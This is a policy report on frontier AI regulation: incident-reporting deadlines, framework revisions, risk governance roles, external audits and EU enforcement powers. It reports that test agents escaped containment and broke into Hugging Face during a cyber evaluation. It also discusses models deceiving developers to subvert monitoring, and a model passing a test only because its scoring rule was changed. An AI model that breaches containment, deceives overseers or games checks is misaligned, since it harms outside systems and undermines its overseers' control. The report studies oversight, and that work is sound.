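According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers can at least confirm from such interruptions that some monitoring exists. But a monitor that often stops harmless work may still miss a carefully disguised attack.

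Outsiders have been able to confirm the models' dangerous capabilities more easily than the effectiveness of the safeguards. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. Mozilla's classification is independent evidence of what the model can do. Nobody has a similar way to confirm that OpenAI's vetting keeps out every attacker.

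OpenAI's limited account of Astra is consistent with its framework. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard the framework sets. To decide whether that conclusion was right, a regulator would need the test results, the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and preferably attempts by outsiders to defeat the complete system.

### Reporting deadlines

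Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines for these reports that depend on the harm, and California's SB 53 sets its own deadlines.

| Law or code | What happened | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the weights | 5 days |
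| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent public threat | 24 hours |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives California's two deadlines for reporting incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, according to SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*).

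Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. Suppose a company learns on 1 June that its model took part in a cyberattack. It must send a first report by 6 June. If it reports on that day and the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update by 4 July. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company with poor monitoring might not learn of the attack until September and could still meet every deadline, so reporting on time doesn't by itself show that a company detects incidents well.

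The reports have to contain information that no framework could include. The first report must cover the harm, the events that led to it and what the company has done in response. By the final report, the company must add an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must keep the records for at least five years.

Companies may worry that filing such a report amounts to admitting wrongdoing. In one of the Code's recitals, or introductory statements, signatories recognise that it does not. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because nothing in the recital prevents the AI Office from using the facts in a report.

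Outsiders will rarely see incident reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public-records law, and the AI Act requires the AI Office to treat those it receives as confidential. OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework to report incidents "within the required deadlines", and describes an internal plan for detecting, investigating and escalating them. The public can read this commitment, but generally has to rely on the company or the authorities to learn whether OpenAI kept it.

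### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Tests like this are dangerous partly because they have to be realistic. The Code requires testers to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses every task would look harmless. It also directs companies to consider the security risks of giving testers that access and to protect the tests against them. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. Without those safeguards, the tests relied more on containment to prevent harm.

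#### What the frameworks covered

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework barely addressed such tests. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed, but only in some cases if the deployment is internal. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the model that reached external systems was unreleased. OpenAI could argue that a model under test had not been deployed, even internally. But the Code's safeguards apply throughout a model's life, so this argument would help OpenAI less in Europe than in California.

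In its framework, OpenAI promises sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted "by default". Whether the incident breached that promise depends on how OpenAI set up the test. If the agents got out despite that containment, OpenAI followed its framework but the safeguard was inadequate. If OpenAI ran the test without it, the company may not have followed its framework, though "by default" leaves room for exceptions. A regulator would need the technical records to tell which happened, because the public text is the same in either case.

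The Preparedness Framework's requirement for safeguards during development did not clearly apply either, because OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. The framework also includes safeguards against misaligned models at the High cyber level, but OpenAI and the Midas Project had already disagreed over when those apply.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a breach of outside systems could not have crossed one. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings might be relevant, depending on whether a test environment counts as such a setting. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers both cyberattacks and loss of control, so a regulator would more naturally look there.

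#### Whether the companies had to report

KQED's view that California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach leaves out part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. But a developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends partly on whether its agents deceived the company in this way, which a regulator would have to establish from the technical records.

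The European duty has no such condition about deception. A recital of the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so an incident during testing can count. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI would have had five days to report the incident after becoming aware of its agents' role.

OpenAI might object that a breach didn't count as a serious incident unless it caused serious harm of a kind listed in the Act. The Act's definition covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, with no separate entry for cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. But OpenAI had signed a Code that expressly gives a deadline for cyberattacks, and would have to explain why it was entitled to ignore that deadline.

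The reporting duty already applied in July, before the European Commission could impose fines. If the incident was still unresolved in August, the duty to send updates would have continued after the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention a report to the AI Office or California, but that isn't evidence that the company failed to send one.

#### Whether the companies had to reassess their frameworks

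Measure 1.3 requires a company to reassess its framework when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Examples include serious incidents and near misses likely to indicate that at least one of the company's models poses unacceptable risks. This reassessment can be due well before the regular yearly one.

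OpenAI's own statements make a strong case that it had reasonable grounds to reassess, and so that the duty to reassess applied. In August, it wrote that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools, and that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It later added that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, although sandboxing was the main measure in its public legal framework for containing a model.

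A rewritten Preparedness Framework wouldn't necessarily satisfy the Code, because the duty concerns the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. OpenAI would need to show that it had reassessed that document. It would also need to update the Model Report for any released model if the incident had materially undermined OpenAI's reasons for considering that model's risks acceptable.

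The duty can extend to companies that had no incident of their own, because Measure 1.3 also counts incidents involving "similar models". Anthropic therefore had to consider what the Hugging Face breach implied for its framework, and OpenAI had to do the same with Anthropic's incidents. Google would almost certainly have had to consider both if it ran comparable tests on a comparable model.

#### What an incident proves

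None of this shows that either company broke the law. The Code requires companies to keep risk acceptable, and even good safeguards sometimes fail. If regulators treated every incident as a breach, companies would have a reason to run less demanding tests or look less hard for problems.

An incident is still evidence about whether the safeguards were adequate. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a company's containment is sound, and that sound containment fails in 1% of years and weak containment in 20%. After a year with a failure, the regulator's confidence should fall to about 31%. After a year without one, it should rise only to about 92%. These figures are invented, but a regulator can usually learn more from an incident than from a year without one, because even weak containment gets through many years without failing.

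A regulator can get that evidence from the incident, the investigation and the company's response, but not from a framework written beforehand. The AI Office's letters after the summer's incidents were one way to ask for it.

#### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, with stronger isolation and more security testing. As of 18 August, much of the work with Astra was still paused.

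It also introduced monitoring with fairly precise rules. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could use the logs to check compliance with these rules, but would find it very difficult to check compliance with a promise of "appropriate" monitoring.

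By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It had teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the research environment. It also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These changes go well beyond what OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework in May, but OpenAI announced them in blog posts rather than in the framework. Putting the 30-minute limit for staff to respond to an alert in the framework would give California's Attorney General a much stronger case if OpenAI quietly extended the limit to three hours.

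## Assigning responsibility and changing the framework

A 30-minute limit for responding to alerts achieves little unless somebody is assigned to respond and somebody else checks that they do. Under Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, a signatory must define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the company (Measure 8.1), give the people responsible enough resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3).

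The company must describe in its Safety and Security Framework how it allocates these responsibilities. The framework is therefore direct evidence of who is supposed to do what, but much weaker evidence that those people have any real influence over a release.

### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities. The Code presumes a company has fulfilled the measure if it assigns all four in the way shown in the last column, as appropriate for its models' risks.

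| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks of the models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer |
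| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

A head of product can therefore own the risks of the model she is about to launch, but she can't also be the executive who monitors them. A company may organise itself differently, but it then has to show that its arrangement defines the responsibilities clearly. The presumption covers only this measure of the Code and does not extend to conformity with Article 55.

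The scheme resembles the "three lines of defence", a common way of organising risk management that the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests for AI developers. The research team manages the risks and answers to the chief executive. A separate risk team under a chief risk officer reports to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit reports to the board or its audit committee. Without these separate reporting lines, a chief executive determined to meet a launch date could keep the risk team's objections from the board.

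On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. The report focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It combines a legal analysis with best practices from other safety-critical industries to set priorities for all three measures and provide a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

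A checklist suits Measure 8.1 fairly well because an inspector can check whether a board committee exists or whether the chief risk officer also runs a product team. But a company could appoint all the right people and then ignore them. The European Commission report also applies the EU principle of *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect. Under that principle, an organisation chart that nobody followed would probably not satisfy the measure.

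Measure 8.2 makes it harder to give people responsibility without resources, since the company's management has to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those people. A risk team with no computing budget could hardly run its own evaluations. The best evidence would be budgets and staffing records, though the numbers need context. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai has 20 to 30 technical staff in its safety teams, which may be plenty or far too few depending on what they have to test.

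Risk culture is the hardest of the three to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leadership and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice. Measure 8.3 lists some signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff use. A framework can promise such a channel, but if nobody has used it for a year, the company might have no problems to report, or its staff might be afraid to report them.

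### Who decides on a release

The table below compares the companies' 2025 voluntary frameworks, drawing on Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs, so their current frameworks may assign roles differently.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An "appropriate governance function" |
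| Who advises or objects | Internal teams and outside experts, with no standing committee | The Safety Advisory Group | No named body |
| What reaches the board | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the decision | Whatever the board's Safety and Security Committee requires | Not described in any detail |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the only executive in the study whose job came close to that of a dedicated risk officer. The officer oversaw the policy but also approved decisions on training and deployment, and the researchers could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The Code's presumption requires those functions to be separate. An officer who had approved a release would be badly placed to criticise it, though Anthropic could reply that approving a release isn't the same as running research or product development.

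Anthropic also shared its decisions with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before a deployment. That gave the board and the trust a chance to object, though it did not in itself give them a veto. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

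OpenAI has a clearer structure for disagreement. Its Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, can reverse the leadership's decisions. But the leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without its participation, so releasing a model without consulting the group would not by itself breach the framework.

Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest for a regulator to check compliance with, because it does not specify which "appropriate governance function" reviews a release.

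As written, none of these three frameworks would qualify for the Code's presumption. Anthropic had no designated board risk committee, although its trust might count as a suitable independent body. Anthropic also didn't describe an internal audit function. OpenAI named neither an executive risk officer nor an internal audit function. The companies may have filled these gaps in the documents they give the AI Office, and they can still meet Measure 8.1 in another way.

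### Why governance scores are so uneven

These gaps are common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for partly similar roles. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework was subject to independent internal audit.

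Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Their frameworks therefore tend to explain how executives decide, but not who checks the decision.

Governance had the study's widest gap between typical and best practice, partly because different companies do well on different elements of it. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee, and NVIDIA scored 75% for risk culture. Most companies have few of the elements of good governance, although almost every element exists at some company.

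Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had the risk officers and auditors that most AI companies lack, which supports the researchers' suggestion that the gap exists mainly because AI companies haven't adopted existing practices. However, some of the companies with the best governance scores have less capable models. They may find it easier to promise elaborate arrangements because they are less likely to face a decision that tests them.

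### Rules for changing a framework

A company can also change who decides, or what they have to consider, by revising its framework. The Code and California's SB 53 both allow this but require the company to explain the change.

Under Measure 1.3, every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. The company must also assess its framework at least every 12 months, counting from the release of its model. A serious incident, a major change in how the company develops models, or safeguards that are becoming less effective can trigger an earlier assessment.

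To assess adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it must record every failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it, and make a plan if further failures are likely.

This record of failures would be some of the best evidence a regulator could get, because the company wrote it about itself. But the Code (Samwald et al.) requires companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, and does not mention sending the assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it. Companies must keep track of their key decisions on risk so that they can show on request that they followed the Code.

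SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so the public may learn the reasons only after a release. Suppose a company relaxes a rule on 1 June and releases a model under the relaxed rule on 5 June. It might not have to publish its reasons until 1 July, although the Attorney General could argue that the old published rule still applied on 5 June. In the EU, the company would have to give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

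#### Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found several places where the new text was less specific or less firm.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
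| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety cases | The company "will" update them through red teaming and revised threat models | The company "may" update them if monitoring makes it necessary |
| Monitoring after release | Lists sources, such as attempted misuse and continued testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
| Competitors' models | No provision | Lets the company consider its marginal risk relative to competitors |
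| Governance | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

The revision, which Google DeepMind announced under the title *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, also added the threshold for harmful manipulation. The title fits that addition but not the changes in the table. The researchers found no changelog or clear justification for those changes, so they lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores.

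Some of the changes may have been sensible. A doubling in the pace of research is difficult to measure, and a single cyber threshold may be easier to apply than two. Google DeepMind may also have kept the three councils and stopped naming them. An outsider can't tell these explanations from a deliberate weakening of the framework, and a changelog is meant to solve that problem.

On the public evidence, the revision would meet only part of Measure 1.3. It had a version number and a date, but apparently no explanation of why these provisions changed. Google could still have complied if it gave the AI Office a fuller changelog, or if the framework it submitted under the Code was a separate document.

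SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, and if this had been Google's California framework, publishing version 3.0 would have met the requirement to publish the new text, but failing to justify the changes would probably have been a violation if they were material. Dropping a numerical benchmark and allowing comparisons with competitors both seem material, since either could change whether the company releases a model. A good reason for adding the manipulation threshold would not have justified the other two changes.

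The researchers note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its commitment to pause, which shows that a company can explain a change properly. But SB 53 sets no standard for how good the reasons must be, so "to simplify the document" might be enough. The Code is stricter because the revised framework must still be state-of-the-art and the company must still assess whether it is adequate.

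### Model Reports as the record of a decision

A regulator judging a particular release has to connect what the company did with the version of the framework in force at the time. Under Commitment 7, the Model Report makes that connection.

Some public system cards already do this in a limited way. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI recorded in the GPT-5 card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluations and concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the "High" threshold. OpenAI's staff also compiled a report on the safeguards for that level. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic explained that it had not run its most comprehensive assessment because the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Without that explanation, someone comparing the release with the policy might have thought Anthropic had skipped a required test.

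Besides the evaluation results and the reasons for accepting the risks, a Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed. It must specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. It must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. For example, the company should report if a model's written reasoning became harder for people to follow, because this would make monitoring less effective.

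The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the full evaluation results. A model could therefore be on sale for about three weeks before officials see the evidence behind the decision.

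The company must update the report when something materially undermines its justification for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month. If the company deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Each update needs its own changelog, so officials can see whether the reasons for accepting a risk changed after the release.

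Companies still have much freedom over what they include in these reports. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that outsiders know little about how companies escalate worrying results. The AI Office could therefore receive two complete reports and still be unable to tell which model was more dangerous.

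Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as when a company decides that it has tested enough. Companies would have to disclose these choices but could still make them as they liked. This would help officials compare reports but would not show which choice was right.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and need not publish one if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would help people defeat the safeguards. SB 53 requires a transparency report without this necessity condition. For a model covered by both laws, the California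 report may therefore be the only account of the release decision that the public is sure to get.

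## Outside audits and checks by regulators

A company writes its own Model Reports and transparency reports, so a regulator who relies on them is relying on the company. Someone else has to repeat the tests or inspect the records to find out whether the reports are right. Outside evaluators and auditors do some of this, usually under a contract with the company they are checking. Officials also have their own powers to check companies, which the European Commission began to use in August 2026.

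### External evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and keep information secure. The company must give them enough access, time and information, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise, it could learn the questions and train its next model to do well on them.

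There are two exemptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. The other applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, which in practice should mean a wider safety margin. The company must justify its use of either exemption in the Model Report.

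The Code is less clear about what makes an evaluator independent. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on independence and qualifications. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the office's proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

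That standard is hard to meet if the developer pays for the evaluation, as it presumably will in most cases. A small testing firm that earned 60% of its income from one developer would have a strong reason not to upset that developer, even if the contract guaranteed the firm's right to publish any findings. A score can reflect such dependence better than a yes or no. Workshop participants suggested clarifications to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

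An external evaluation mainly provides evidence of adequacy, because it tests whether the model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. It provides much less evidence of whether the company kept its other promises, such as those about who would approve the release. A good result has no special legal effect. The company still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can disagree.

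The European Commission treats outside evaluators as a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, but Article 55 doesn't mention them. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its internal tests were enough, though it would have to persuade the Commission.

### Annual audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year of whether they comply with their safety frameworks, according to the National Law Review. The full report goes to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the public gets a redacted summary. The developer hires the auditor and so presumably pays for the audit.

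This should help with a problem in California, where the attorney general may learn of a broken promise only if an employee or a watchdog reports it. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive a report on the subject every year, but its value will depend on how thorough the auditor is. If a company skipped ten of 200 promised tests and the auditor checked 20 of the 200 at random, the auditor would have about a 34% chance of missing all ten.

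A clean audit is also weak evidence that the framework was any good, because a developer that promised only light testing, and carried it out, should pass. Auditors also can't easily check vague promises, such as a promise that testing will be "appropriate". An honest auditor might report that the promise was too vague to audit, which would at least be useful to readers of the public summary, but one who wanted to keep the client might accept the company's own interpretation.

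Passing the audit doesn't appear to protect a developer from a penalty, though the attorney general would probably be less inclined to sue if the auditor had found no problems. A bad report would be strong evidence against the developer. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer an undemanding auditor, and the audits' usefulness will depend largely on how strictly Illinois enforces auditor independence.

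Illinois's ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk and framework compliance takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits. During that year, a developer could face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow its framework, but the state would not yet have an auditor's report to compare with the claim.

Congress could also change the arrangement before it starts. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would override some state laws, has its own requirement for independent audits.

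### California's laws on auditors and assessments

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to use any. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two more laws that should make credible assessors easier to find. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

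A frontier developer complies with state law largely by following the framework it published under SB 53. An assessment under SB 813 may therefore mostly check whether the developer followed that framework, like the audits in Illinois. CIO Dive describes SB 813 as letting verifiers assess companies, not as requiring companies to be assessed. If the process is voluntary, a company that wants an assessment will presumably pay for it.

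A voluntary system tends to attract companies that expect to pass. Whether this is a serious problem depends partly on how courts treat a good result. A judge who treated it as ordinary evidence could ask how thorough the assessment had been. But if a good result gave a company a defence against claims from people its model had harmed, companies would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier. CIO Dive doesn't mention such a defence.

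AB 1405 may help in choosing an auditor, but being on a register doesn't make a particular audit reliable. A qualified, independent auditor could still have too little time or never see the relevant records.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who gets a nearly finished model for two weeks can't see how the company reached that version. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

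The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines embedded evaluators as qualified, independent outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could check both whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. They might find, for example, that a model failed a safety test in March and passed it in April only because staff had changed the scoring rule. They could also examine models that the company uses only internally.

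How much outside evaluators find will depend on the terms they work under, which the AI Office plans to discuss at a workshop in January 2027. One question is whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and logs of internal use. Another is how to settle a dispute if they want to widen their investigation and the company refuses. The workshop will also cover what evaluators may publish, when a company may delay or redact their findings, and whether evaluators should state in their report when the missing material affects their conclusions.

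Long access may weaken evaluators' independence, because people who work beside the same staff for a year may come to think of them as colleagues or hope to join them. The AI Office suggests rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

A pledge to host evaluators has no obvious legal effect, and a company could withdraw it. But if Anthropic or OpenAI put the pledge in its California framework, it would have to keep the pledge or publish a reason for changing it. In Europe, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations. If embedded evaluation became an established part of the state of the art, signatories might have to explain why they didn't use it.

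The table compares these checks. Some entries are tentative because nobody has yet carried out an Illinois audit and the terms of the embedded evaluations may vary.

| Check | What it mainly tests | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Legal effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the Code | Adequacy | Presumably the company | The company, and the AI Office through the Model Report | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption |
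| Annual audit in Illinois | Adherence | Presumably the developer | Two state offices in full; the public in summary | No apparent protection from penalties |
| Assessment under California's SB 813 | Compliance with state law, so probably adherence | Presumably the company | Not clear | Not clear |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially both | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | None by itself |

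### The Commission's powers

The European Commission can check developers' claims without having a contract with them. It publishes the current text of the four most relevant articles of the AI Act: Article 91 on requests for information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines.

#### Asking for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must reply. Its lawyers can do this on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

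Suppose a company promises in its framework that filters will stop people from using a model to plan cyberattacks. The AI Office could ask for the filter tests, their dates and the number of attacks that got through. The company would still be describing its own conduct, but its reply would be better evidence than the framework because the company would risk a fine for a misleading answer.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before sending a request. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, and says that it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Such informal contacts can be quick and candid, but outsiders can't tell what a company said in them.

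#### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to assess compliance if the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

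The kind of access officials have affects what they can test. An API to the released product would let them test whether its filters block a request for malicious software, but it might not show what the model could do if someone got past those filters. To test both, officials would need the product as customers use it and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

Testing that second version would be risky, as the companies' experiments had shown that summer. The Commission is building secure environments where it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. These environments would need to contain the models at least as well as the developers do.

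#### Requesting changes

The Commission can ask the company to put safeguards in place if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (activeMind.legal, *Article 93*).

Article 93 lets the Commission request "appropriate measures" to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly this provision doesn't mention Article 55. To request better safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first. It could still restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation where this was necessary and appropriate.

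A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In the cyberattack example, the company might offer to limit the model's hacking functions to vetted customers. If the Commission made this binding, the company's own promise would become an enforceable obligation, roughly as under SB 53, except that officials would have examined the promise before accepting it.

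#### Imposing fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California.

The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine for breaching the Act itself, including Article 55, so the gap in Article 93 doesn't prevent a fine for poor risk management. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures over information and access, but Article 101 sets the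 same maximum, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for all these violations.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission has to give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. It must take account of commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that faithfully followed the Code could perhaps argue that it was not negligent.

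### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

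One of the two sets of questions concerned safety and security and went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders. It also asked how they monitored models after release. A copy of a company's framework would not fully answer these questions, because they are largely about what the company does in practice.

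The other set, about copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv and Mondaq. On 1 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission had sent requests in two main areas to more than 30 companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Some later reports imply that all of these companies received questions about safety. The number that did is not public, but it is probably much smaller, because few companies make models with systemic risk.

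The Commission has not named the recipients. Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, though he confirmed recent talks with both about cybersecurity. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left some developers out because it was already in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore still be under scrutiny, and has not necessarily satisfied the Commission.

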